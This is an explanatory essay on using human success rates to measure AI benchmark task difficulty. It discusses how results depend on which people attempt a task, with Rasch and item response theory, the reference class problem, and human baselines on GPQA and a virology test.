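# Human success probability as a measure of task difficulty: the problem of defining who attempts the task

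## The measure and the question of who attempts the task

One measure of a task's difficulty is human success probability, the chance that a person who attempts the task will complete it. A task that nine people in ten complete is easier by this measure than a task that one in ten completes. Examiners have long graded test questions by the proportion of candidates who answer correctly, and researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems could grade their tasks in the same way. But the probability depends on who attempts the task as well as on the task itself, so it can change greatly from one group of people to another.

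*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that involves finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a simulation in oxDNA, a software package that models the motion of molecules. Kwa and colleagues rate this as nine minutes' work. Suppose fifty biophysicists who run oxDNA every week attempted the task, and so did fifty web developers who had never heard of it. All would be skilled professionals, but most of the biophysicists would probably recognise a wrong setting, while many of the web developers would run out of time or patience. If 45 of the biophysicists and 15 of the web developers succeeded, the task would have a success rate of 90% or 30% depending on the group, and both figures would be correct.

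### Terms

A benchmark is a set of tasks on which researchers test an AI system, counting how many it completes. Each task consists of instructions, a place to enter the solution and a scoring rule that sorts solutions into successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe METR's tasks this way in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR is the research non-profit where Kwa and colleagues did their work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that a task must be a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split up and share out. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

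An attempt is one person's recorded try at one task, under stated rules about time, tools and when the try counts as abandoned. The success rate is the share of human attempts that meet the task's scoring criterion. It is often only a rough estimate of human success probability. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically collects about four attempts per task, and with four attempts the rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

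The protocol of an attempt consists of the instructions, time limit, permitted aids, pay and answer format. It also affects the success rate. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) points out that a task that is hard on a single try may be much easier with several tries.

A baseliner is a person who attempts benchmark tasks so that researchers can measure human performance. Kwa and colleagues recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as baseliners. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top hundred universities. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and plan experiments, used 24 baseliners whose own research was directly relevant to their tasks. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and the researchers also paid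 each of them to read in the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

The reference population is the group of people whom a success rate or completion time is supposed to describe. Baseliners are at best a sample from it, and even a careful description of the sample may not identify the population. For example, the 24 people in TasteVal might represent machine-learning researchers in general, or the strongest of them after 4 to 16 hours of preparation. TasteVal uses the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline, which suggests the stronger group.

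People within any such group differ in several ways that affect whether they succeed. One is expertise, meaning general knowledge and skill in the task's field. David Rein, a METR researcher who co-wrote the paper by Kwa and colleagues, gave an example in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan recorded in late September 2025 and published in January 2026. The task is to find a collision in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm, which means finding two inputs that produce the same output. Attacks on ordinary MD5 have been published, but someone attempting the task has to know which of them apply and how to adapt them, so a cryptographer starts far ahead of other programmers.

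Tool familiarity is prior experience with the specific software, framework or technique that a task requires. In one task from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is to speed up a Python program for testing trades on past data roughly thirtyfold by writing custom CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics card. An excellent Python programmer who has never written a CUDA kernel has plenty of expertise but lacks familiarity with the tool.

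Context is knowledge about a particular codebase, project or organisation that the task description does not supply. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers on some repair jobs from METR's code. A time limit turns a gap that large into a gap in success rates. If a maintainer needs twenty minutes and a contractor needs three hours, the maintainer succeeds and the contractor fails under a one-hour limit.

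A recruiter can judge expertise fairly well from a CV, but the CV may not show whether the person has used oxDNA, and an outsider will almost never have the context. Two samples of people that look identical on paper can therefore have quite different chances of success at the same task.

### Why AI evaluators want a scale of difficulty

Scores on different benchmarks cannot be compared directly. If one AI system completes 80% of the tasks on one benchmark and another completes 20% of the tasks on a second, nobody can tell which system is better without knowing how hard the two sets of tasks are. Giving both systems the same benchmark does not always help, because a benchmark only shows differences between systems within a limited range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two early language models, GPT and GPT-2, which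 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Similarly, OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. AI systems have tended to progress from the bottom of a benchmark's range to the top in months or a few years.

Before METR's work, Rein said, people got round this by comparing systems informally. AI systems could do simple problems in 2017 and much harder ones in 2025, so there had plainly been a lot of progress, but how much was a matter of opinion. Lewis (2026) takes this complaint further in *General capability*. Benchmark scores lack a thermometer's property that each extra degree always means the same amount of extra heat. They can show that one system is better than another but not by how much, which leaves questions about the speed of progress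 unanswered.

Ho and colleagues built a scale from AI results alone. Their statistical model gives each AI system a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen so that a system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Using 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, they could place systems on one scale even when those systems had never been tested on the same benchmark. The scale has no natural unit. GPT-5's capability number is about 2.6, and Ho and colleagues concede that the meaning of this number by itself is not clear. They suggest reading the numbers as multiples of the gap between two well-known models, or converting them into human working time.

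The main attraction of human success rates as a measure of task difficulty is that anyone can understand them. A reader who has never used GPT-4 still understands what it means for one person in five to manage a task. That advantage is lost if the reader does not know which group of people the figure describes.

### The candidate scales and Rein's objection

In the interview, Filan asked why METR had settled on completion time when it could have measured the difficulty of a task in other ways. The scales he put to Rein were these:

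- a rating from people, say from 1 to 10, of how hard the task is;
- the number of years of education that someone needs in order to do it;
- the probability that people succeed when they try it;
- an Elo rating, the system from chess that infers strength from who beats whom, which needs some form of competition and so suits a game like Go better than most work;
- the time that people take to complete it.

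He also mentioned messiness, a rating of how tidy or how tangled a task is, which METR had already examined alongside completion time.

Rein answered that METR had tried some alternatives but by no means all of them. The first of his two doubts about success probability was about what it would measure. He expected both success probability and difficulty ratings to track how much expertise a task demands, which existing benchmarks already cover. People usually show that one AI system is smarter than another by showing that it can solve problems fewer people can solve. AI systems progressed in this way from common-sense questions to roughly PhD-level science questions, and then to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Yet systems that could handle Olympiad problems still failed at errands such as booking a flight, or slightly harder ones, and METR wanted a measure that would help explain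 the contrast. This is a reason for METR to prefer another scale, but not an objection to success probability for someone who wants to know how rare an ability is.

His other doubt is about the measure itself. To use success probability, he said, researchers must specify the exact distribution of people who attempt the tasks, and that choice becomes "very load-bearing", meaning that the measured difficulty depends heavily on it. The distribution includes both who may take part and the proportions of different kinds of people. Suppose again that oxDNA users fix the files 90% of the time and newcomers 30% of the time. A sample with equal numbers of each gives a success rate of 60%, while a sample with one user for every nine newcomers gives 36%. A researcher who advertised in a physics department and one who advertised on a freelancing site would therefore publish different difficulties for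 the same task, even if both calculated correctly.

Sampling from the general population would not make the measure work. Rein rejected timing random people off the street because they do not ordinarily do these tasks. Measuring their success rates would be even less useful, because hardly any of them could fix the oxDNA files, write the CUDA kernels or break the modified MD5. The success rates for all these tasks would be near zero, so the measure could not distinguish their difficulty.

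Success probability depends on who attempts the task for AI agents as well as for people. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define a task's success probability only for a fixed AI agent and a fixed grader, since another agent may succeed more or less often at the same task. They compare a task to a school assignment, which has an intended level but challenges each pupil differently. *DARE* (2026) measures difficulty as the rate at which AI agents fail to repair faulty software. The researchers split the agents into groups and compared the groups' failure rates on 500 tasks. The groups ranked the tasks similarly enough to justify a common measure, although the rates themselves depend on which agents are included. Human groups may not agree as closely. The biophysicists and the web developers, for example, would very likely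 disagree about whether the oxDNA files are harder to fix than a broken web page.

### Definitions that leave the group open

Published definitions of difficulty often don't specify who attempts the task. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, imagine ranking all the possible questions in a field by the probability that "a competent human expert" would answer each correctly on the first attempt. This definition specifies the number of attempts but not who counts as a competent expert. For an unusual diagnosis, one of their examples of a hard question, the expert could be a family doctor, a hospital specialist or someone who has published on the disease, and their chances of answering correctly might range from slight to nearly certain. It is also unclear whether the probability is for one typical expert or for an expert drawn at random from all of them. These ambiguities matter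 little to Esposito and Zhang's argument, which is about the short supply of people who can write hard questions, but anyone estimating the probability for a particular question would have to resolve them.

Benchmark builders face the same choice. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guideline for people who write command-line tasks for AI agents, takes what is hard for "a human expert" as a reasonable starting point for difficulty. It then rules out any task that "an average undergraduate student" could solve in under a few days. The guideline therefore uses two reference populations and doesn't specify a field of study for either. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an analysis of METR's data, suggests that imperfect human baselines may be hiding patterns in the AI results and raises the question of who counts as an expert.

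*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people across a wide range of mental abilities, explicitly specifies a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A second team could recruit from the same population and expect similar success rates. This population suits tests of memory or everyday reasoning, but on specialist software tasks most success rates would be close to zero, as they would be for random passers-by.

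METR chose human completion time, rather than success probability, as its measure of difficulty. An AI system's time horizon is the time humans take to complete the tasks at which the system is predicted to succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's at about four minutes. METR usually computes a task's human time from successful attempts only. Its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still uses human time as the scale of difficulty and adds much longer tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Filan objected in the interview that completion time must depend on the choice of people as heavily as success probability does, and Rein was not so sure.

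## What theory says about success rates in different groups

Educational testers ran into Rein's objection long before AI benchmarks existed. Their oldest framework is classical test theory, which Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick set out at length in their 1968 textbook *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*. It defines the difficulty of an item (a single test question) as the proportion of the tested group who answer it correctly. Difficulty in this sense is a success rate, so easier questions have higher values.

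Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory and Their Applications*, call this statistic "group dependent" but do not consider it useless. Testers used it to build every important test up to the end of the 1960s. It works well when the people who try out the questions resemble those who will later sit the exam, as when an exam board tries its questions on a few hundred sixteen-year-olds and then sets the exam for sixteen-year-olds. No human population will later sit an AI benchmark, so somebody has to decide which people the baseliners represent.

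### The Rasch model

Working out how far a success rate can move requires a model that separates the person from the task. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch published the simplest one in 1960. It gives each person an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, both on the same scale, and the probability that the person succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

The chance of success depends only on the gap between the person's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, b. When the two are equal, the person succeeds half the time. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and to 88% when it is two units above, and it falls to 27% when ability is one unit below.

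A group contains people of many abilities, so its success rate is the average of p over all of them. If g(θ) is the distribution of ability in the group, then

success rate = ∫ p(θ, b) g(θ) dθ.

If four groups with mean abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2 attempt a task with b = 0, their success rates are about 30%, 50%, 70% and 84%. This assumes that ability within each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table adds an easier task and a harder one.

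| Mean ability of the group | Easier task (b = −1) | Middle task (b = 0) | Harder task (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 30% | 16% |
| 0 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 84% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 93% | 84% | 70% |

A success rate of 70% appears once for each of the three tasks. It could come from average people attempting an easy task or very able people attempting a hard one. From the 70% alone, a reader can tell how far the people's ability exceeded the task's difficulty, but not how able the people were or how hard the task was.

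The spread of ability within a group also affects its success rate. A person exactly at the mean of the most able group has an 88% chance at the middle task, but the group's rate is 84%, because the chances of people below the mean fall further below 88% than the chances of people above it rise. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the rate would fall to 78% with the same mean. Two laboratories could therefore recruit people of the same average ability and still publish different rates.

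Under this model, the order of the tasks by success rate is the same in every group, whatever the group's mean or spread, and the task with the lowest b always has the highest rate. A benchmark builder who only wanted to rank tasks from easy to hard could recruit almost anyone. But this depends on the assumption that people differ in only one ability, which fails because they also differ in how familiar they are with the tools.

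### Tool familiarity and the order of tasks

Consider again the task of writing custom CUDA kernels. Suppose that programmers who have written such kernels before succeed 80% of the time, and that equally expert programmers who have not succeed 10% of the time. If f is the share of familiar people in the group, the success rate is

0.80f + 0.10(1 − f) = 0.10 + 0.70f.

Every ten percentage points of familiar people add seven points to the rate. It can be anything from 10% to 80% while general expertise stays the same throughout. (Average completion times mix in the same way, though they may not swing as far.)

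Another task, perhaps a tricky bug in ordinary Python code, might have a 45% success rate for everyone, whether or not they know CUDA. In a group where a fifth of the people have used CUDA, the kernel task has a success rate of 24%, so it looks much harder than the bug. In a group where four fifths have used it, the rate is 66% and the kernel task looks easier. The order flips when half the group has used CUDA, because 0.10 + 0.70f = 0.45 at f = 0.5.

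Disagreement about which of two tasks is harder is a worse problem than a difference in the overall level of success rates. If one laboratory's rates were all too high by some regular amount, another laboratory could adjust for it, but no such adjustment will reconcile two laboratories that rank the tasks differently.

The reversal can happen even among people who differ only along a single scale of ability, if success depends more sharply on ability for some tasks than for others. *Some Latent Trait Models*, Allan Birnbaum's chapter in Lord and Novick's textbook, describes a model with an extra number for each item, its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Rasch's model is the special case in which all items have the same discrimination. To check whether real test questions fit that special case, Birnbaum looked at five English-language tests with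 a sample of 3,805 people. Even after he set aside the most and least discriminating 5% of questions, the correlations between answering a question correctly and doing well on the whole test ran from about 0.31 to 0.67, and their spread was at least five times what chance would produce.

Curves with different slopes cross, so which of two items is easier can depend on the candidate's ability. Hambleton and Jones give statistics for twelve illustrative items. If we put these into the formula with its usual scaling, item 4 is easier than item 3 for weak candidates but harder for strong ones. People of ability −2 answer item 3 correctly 11% of the time and item 4 22% of the time, while people of ability 1 answer them correctly 83% and 60% of the time.

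### Sampling error and the choice of population

The usual way to make an estimated success rate more reliable is to collect more data. If two people out of five succeed at a task, the estimated rate is 40%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3% to 85.3%. The lower end is the true probability at which five attempts would yield two or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the one at which they would yield two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. With 20 successes in 50 attempts, the interval shrinks to 26–55%, and with 200 in 500, it shrinks to 36–44%.

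Collecting more attempts does not correct for the choice of people. Suppose a laboratory wants to estimate the success rate for the kernel task in a population where half the people know CUDA. The true rate is 45%, but the laboratory recruits through a website where only one visitor in ten knows CUDA, and the success rate among those visitors is 17%. Collecting 500 attempts would produce about 85 successes and an interval of roughly 14–21%, which is narrow but far below 45%. An interval from only five attempts, as in the example above, would at least have been wide enough to make readers suspicious.

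Milletarì and Kundu make the matching point about tasks when they warn that more attempts by an AI agent cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. They split the uncertainty in an average success rate into a part that comes from differences between tasks and a part that comes from luck in individual runs. Repeating the runs reduces only the luck. Their formula works just as well with people in place of tasks. If M people each make N independent tries, the variance of the success rate is

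(τ² + w/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance in people's personal chances of success and w is the average variance of a single try. In the half-familiar population, five people who try the kernel task once each give a standard error of 22 percentage points. If those five could each try it a hundred times with no memory of earlier tries, the standard error would still be 16 points, because the estimate would still depend on which five people turned up.

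### What item response theory repairs

The models of Rasch and Birnbaum belong to a family called item response theory (IRT). Psychometricians developed IRT partly because classical measures of a task's difficulty depend on the group that attempts it. IRT is meant to let researchers get the same difficulty estimate from different groups.

Georg Rasch (1977) recalls in *On Specific Objectivity* how he came to the idea. In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted a study of 125 young people who had had serious reading difficulties at school. They had read harder texts as they improved, so their error counts from different years were not comparable. Rasch had about 500 schoolchildren read two or three of the texts each, and found that their errors on one text were roughly proportional to their errors on another. He could therefore write the expected number of errors as a number for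 the child multiplied by a number for the text. When he compared one child's results on two texts, the child's number cancelled out. Years later he showed this to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch. Frisch was so struck by it that Rasch thought it over and decided a few days later that the cancellation was the important thing.

The same cancellation works for tasks that people either complete or fail. Take two tasks with b = 0 and b = 1, and look only at people who complete exactly one of them. In the Rasch model the odds of completing a task are exp(θ − b). The ratio of people who complete only the easier task to people who complete only the harder one is then

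exp(θ − 0) / exp(θ − 1) = exp(1) ≈ 2.7,

and θ has disappeared. Among people of ability −1, about 24% complete only the easier task and 9% only the harder one. Among people of ability 3, the figures are 11% and 4%. In both groups 73% of those who complete exactly one task complete the easier one, so a researcher would find the same gap of one unit between the tasks from either group.

Rasch called this property specific objectivity. The comparison is objective because it does not depend on which people attempt the tasks. It is specific because it holds only within a stated frame of reference, a definite collection of people, tasks and possible outcomes. *Specific objectivity* quotes a statement in which he limits the claim to individuals "within a class considered". The researcher must define that class but need not sample it representatively.

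In *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement* (1968), Benjamin Wright, an American follower of Rasch, deliberately tested Rasch's method under bad conditions. He used the answers of 976 beginning law students to 48 reading questions from the Law School Admission Test, and calibrated the test separately on the 325 weakest students, who all scored 23 or lower, and the 303 strongest, who all scored 33 or higher. The older method, based on percentiles, produced two curves that did not overlap anywhere, while Rasch's produced two that nearly coincided over the whole range of scores, with a slight systematic difference. The result is impressive, but everyone in the sample was a law student reading English prose, and the questions did not require specialized knowledge, such as CUDA, that only some of them had learned.

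The relative difficulty of items can stay similar across more varied groups when the skill is basic enough. *ROAR-CAT*, a study of a computerised reading test, found correlations of 0.82, 0.85 and 0.93 between word difficulties in a calibration group and those in three school samples that differed in age, income and language background. The invented word "hust" was harder to judge than "ggnoi" in all the samples, by between 3.55 and 3.81 units.

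People who succeed at every task or fail every task don't help show which tasks are harder. Rasch illustrated this with two ashtrays dropped from six heights. Both survived the low drops and broke in the high ones, so only drops from the middle heights showed that the heavy ashtray was stronger. Random passers-by would likewise fail specialist software tasks, so their results would not show which of those tasks are harder.

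IRT can also join results from groups that attempted different tasks, as long as some tasks are shared. Each analysis has an arbitrary zero, often the average ability of its own group. If a shared task has a difficulty of 0.5 in one group's analysis and −0.5 in another's, the second group must be one unit more able, and adding 1 to all of its task difficulties puts them on the first group's scale. *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank* describes a project that used this approach for 220 visual puzzles, too many for one person to attempt. The researchers divided the puzzles into ten sets and added six common puzzles to link them. Classical methods can sometimes link results too. *Effect of examinee ability on test equating invariance* simulated candidates of low, medium and high ability, and found that a classical method based on percentiles performed reasonably well compared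 with the Rasch model and a more complex IRT model.

### Does the repair matter in practice?

In 1998 Xitao Fan published a much-cited comparison of classical and IRT statistics on a large educational dataset. Progar and Sočan (2008) report in *An empirical comparison of Item Response Theory and Classical Test Theory* that Fan's classical and IRT difficulty estimates correlated above 0.90, and that the IRT estimates were no more stable across samples than the classical ones. If so, IRT would seem to offer very little advantage over the simpler classical statistics.

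Marosszeky, Shores and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *A Psychometric Replication of Fan (1998)*. They reran and extended Fan's analysis on another large sample and found that classical difficulties did change between high-ability and low-ability groups, while Rasch-model difficulties stayed largely the same. They also objected to using correlations to test stability. A correlation can be high even when success rates change substantially. In the table of Rasch-model success rates above, the three tasks have rates of 70%, 50% and 30% in the group with mean ability 0, and 93%, 84% and 70% in the group with mean ability 2. The two sets of rates have a correlation of 0.99, although every task's rate differs by at least 23 percentage points between the groups.

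Fan's result is acceptable for ranking exam questions, but not for stating that 30% of people can do a task, because that claim is only about the level of success.

Progar and Sočan's own results were closer to Fan's. They used schoolchildren's answers to 39 mathematics items and 37 science items from an international survey in six European countries, and compared groups by grade, sex and country. Classical and IRT item statistics were about equally stable across the groups. Progar and Sočan concluded that IRT statistics were generally more stable, but only when the researcher used a model that suited the data.

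To turn even a perfectly stable b into the share of people who will succeed, a researcher still has to put it back into the average over g(θ), which means choosing a population. IRT does let the researcher estimate b from whoever is available and choose the population later, but it needs a lot of data. Hambleton and Jones give 200 to 500 people as the usual requirement for classical item statistics and more than 500 for IRT, while AI evaluators often have only a handful of attempts per task.

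### Where the repair fails

*Ethnic differential item functioning in the assessment of quality of life* states that the stability of IRT difficulties depends on a single underlying ability. Progar and Sočan's science questions met this condition less well than their mathematics questions, and fewer of them fit the model. One factor explained 38% of the shared variance in science, compared with 52% in mathematics, and about half the science questions failed a test of fit, compared with 30% in mathematics. A benchmark that covers molecular simulation, graphics-card programming and cryptography probably draws on more separate abilities than these questions, which were written for primary-school children.

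A related failure occurs when a task is harder for one group than for another even among people of equal ability. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning and usually treat it as a fault in the question. *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* reports a typical case, in which the researchers dropped a question from the analysis because it functioned differently for trainee teachers and business students.

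Dropping the question works when it is one bad question among many good ones. The CUDA task is a much more extreme case. If all the programmers have ability 0, the task's difficulty is b = −1.4 for those who have used CUDA, 80% of whom succeed, and b = 2.2 for those who haven't, 10% of whom succeed. This difference of 3.6 units is wider than the gap between the weakest and strongest groups in the table. If half the sample had used CUDA, a researcher who fitted one difficulty to everyone would get about 0.2, which is wrong for every person in the sample. The Python bug that everyone solves 45% of the time has the same difficulty, so the analysis would treat two very different tasks as interchangeable. A benchmark builder can't simply remove tasks like this, because much professional work requires particular tools.

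IRT also cannot compare task difficulty across groups from the data alone when the groups have no tasks in common. If biophysicists attempt only simulation tasks and web developers attempt only web tasks, adding 1 to the ability of every biophysicist and to the difficulty of every simulation task leaves each θ − b unchanged. The predicted success probabilities also stay the same, so the model fits the data equally well whether simulation tasks are harder than web tasks, easier or equally difficult. To find out which, the researcher needs some people who attempt both kinds of task, or must assume something about how able the two groups are, which the method was supposed to avoid. Contest records bring a further complication, because contestants often choose which problems to attempt.

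The widest gap between groups may be between people and AI systems. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses IRT instead of the average failure rate for 25 AI benchmarks, on the grounds that a strong model's failure is better evidence of difficulty than a weak model's. That reasoning is sound for comparing AI models, but the resulting difficulties may not apply to people. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared IRT difficulties from language models with several human-based measures and found little or no positive correlation on most datasets. The correlations were weak but positive for ARC, a set of school science questions, and mostly absent or negative for MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test across many subjects.

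*RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.34 between language models' error rates on mathematics problems and human ratings of difficulty. IRT difficulties estimated from 35 sets of model responses correlated with the human ratings about as well. IRT difficulties estimated from only 11 models, all from the Qwen family, correlated poorly with both the human ratings and the models' accuracy. Although IRT separates ability from difficulty, the results still depended on which models took the test.

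### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability call this difficulty the reference class problem. Someone attempting the oxDNA task might have trained as a physicist, work as a programmer and never have used oxDNA. Physicists, programmers and newcomers to oxDNA succeed at different rates, and she belongs to all three classes, so her chance of success seems to depend on which class one puts her in.

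Using the narrowest class that fits her doesn't solve the problem, because classes can always get narrower. Physicists who became programmers and have never used oxDNA could be narrowed to those who also slept badly, or who once fixed a similar bug in another package. Eventually the class contains one person making one attempt, and its success rate is either 0% or 100%, which records what happened to her but no longer measures the task.

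One could try to narrow the class until no further division changes the success rate. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that nobody could verify this with finite data, since it would have to hold for every possible division of the class. The paper argues that statistical methods can still reduce the problem when researchers predict a great many individual probabilities at once, but cannot solve it for a single individual. A benchmark with a few attempts per task has little of the data these methods need.

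Many philosophers regarded the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is the frequency of an outcome within some class. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the rival theories also face it, at least in any version substantial enough to guide people's reasoning and decisions. Hájek distinguishes a metaphysical problem, about what the probability is, from an epistemological one, about which probability to rely on. His answer to the metaphysical problem is that a probability is always the probability of an outcome given some condition, so there is no unconditional probability that someone completes the oxDNA task. There is one probability given that she runs oxDNA every week, and another given that she has never heard of it.

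On this view, a task has no human success probability until someone names a class of people. Naming one makes the question well defined, but Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem of which class to use remains. Data on the task can't settle this, because the choice depends on what someone wants to know. An employer who wants to know whether an AI system could replace a biophysicist needs the success rate among biophysicists, while someone worried that the system could let a novice do a biophysicist's work needs the rate among novices.

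## Experiments that give the same tasks to different people or under different conditions

The figures in the oxDNA and CUDA examples are invented, so they only illustrate how much a success rate could change. Measuring how much it changes in practice requires giving the same tasks to different people or under different conditions. The best evidence of this kind comes mostly from question-and-answer tests, which take minutes per attempt, whereas a software task can take hours.

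### Specialists and outsiders on GPQA

In November 2023, Rein and seven colleagues released GPQA, a benchmark of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Specialists wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them, as did skilled outsiders who had or were pursuing PhDs in other fields. For example, a physicist might get a question about organic chemistry.

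The specialists earned almost $100 an hour on average. The outsiders could search the web freely, were offered large bonuses for correct answers, and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. The specialists still answered 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for the outsiders, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Guessing at random among the four options would give 25%. If people guessed this way whenever they didn't know the answer, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%.

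Both groups were PhD-level scientists, so that description alone does not determine the success rate. If a laboratory recruited equal numbers of biologists, physicists and chemists and assigned the questions at random, only a third of the attempts would come from specialists, and the success rate would be about 44%.

Many accounts of GPQA give the specialists' accuracy as 74% instead of 65%. Rein and his colleagues read what the specialists wrote about the questions they got wrong, and in about a quarter of these cases the specialist acknowledged or described their own mistake. Counting those answers as agreement with the question writer raises 65% to 74%. The higher figure is the better guide to how many questions had an objectively correct answer, which is what the researchers wanted to know. But the success rate is still 65%, because a specialist who makes a careless slip has failed the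 attempt. The 26% not counted as agreement includes some faulty questions and some good ones that specialists got wrong without realising it. We cannot distinguish these by success rate, because a question with the wrong answer marked as correct looks very hard.

AI developers usually test their models on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Rein and his colleagues kept a question if most outsiders got it wrong and either both specialists got it right or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which collected human scores on many benchmarks in 2026, lists 81.2% for the specialists and 21.9% for the outsiders on this subset. The gap between the groups is 59 percentage points on Diamond and 31 on the full set. Both gaps come from the same answers, but selecting questions by who had answered them correctly widened the gap and pushed the outsiders'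 score below the 25% expected from guessing.

OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). They scored 69.7%, according to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. OpenAI's model o1 scored 77.3%, and the company announced that it was the first model to surpass human experts on the benchmark. However, o1 scored lower than the original specialists, who scored 81.2%. OpenAI's sample probably gives the fairer comparison, because its experts' answers were not used to choose the questions. But OpenAI did not state in the announcement how many experts took part or how long they had, so the two samples may also have differed in other ways.

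Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an online table of results, gives the 65% and 34% from the full set as the human scores for Diamond. A model that scored 75% on Diamond would beat the expert score in that table and OpenAI's expert score, but not the original specialists' score. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) attributes contradictory claims about AI and human ability partly to such differences in the human sample.

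The choice no longer affects the conclusion about the best models, which have largely saturated the benchmark. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, while GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond in tests by Artificial Analysis.

Specialists also differ from one another. In *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemical reasoning, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions. Their scores averaged 73.3% and ranged from 68.3% to 80.0%. Chance alone would typically produce a range of about five points among eight equally able people, so most of this 12-point range probably reflects differences in ability. One chemist scored 94.1% on questions from his own domain, which is at least 14 points above his overall score, since nobody exceeded 80.0% overall.

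### Virologists and their declared specialisms

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) goes much further in matching people to questions. It comes from SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

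In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, each virologist answered questions tailored to their self-declared areas of expertise, and the average score was only 22.1%. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. An answer was correct only if it identified every true statement in a list of 4 to 10, so random guessing would succeed 6% of the time on the shortest lists and 0.1% on the longest.

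Because of this matching, each question has its own reference population, made up of the virologists who consider themselves good at the method in question, and 22.1% is an average over many such populations. A question about counting virus particles would go to virologists who listed that among their strengths, and a question about sequencing would go to a different set of people. The success rate among virologists in general is probably lower, but how much lower is unknown because SecureBio did not set out to test people on methods outside their specialisms. The virologists also declared their own specialisms, so a population could include a confident beginner and leave out a modest veteran.

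SecureBio made this choice because researchers with a failed experiment usually take it to a colleague who has spent years on that technique, and it wanted to know whether AI could replace that colleague. But the matching meant that each virologist took a different test, and some tests may have been easier than others. SecureBio therefore compared AI models with each virologist on the questions that virologist was given. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists this way. Comparing o3's 43.8% on the whole test with the virologists' 22.1% is less exact because it leaves out this step. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the text-only questions, with 52% for the AI model Beam and 21.1% for experts.

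Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave questions from the same test to ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science. With ordinary web access, these novices answered 5.1% correctly, compared with 22.2% for the experts. This comparison is rougher than the one for GPQA because there were so few novices and they did not get tailored questions.

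### Several levels of expertise on one scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used the human scores it had collected to extend the scale that Ho and colleagues had built from AI results. It treated each human group as another AI model and estimated its capability number in the same way. The analysis included models up to GPT-5, whose estimated capability was 2.81.

| Human group | Capability number | When AI models reached this level |
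|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | not reached by GPT-5 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

AI reached human level on technical and scientific benchmarks as early as 2022 or will reach it as late as 2027, depending on which group of people it is compared with. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 2.54 and followed the Rasch formula, average humans would score 12% on it, skilled generalists 27%, domain experts 50% and top performers 88%.

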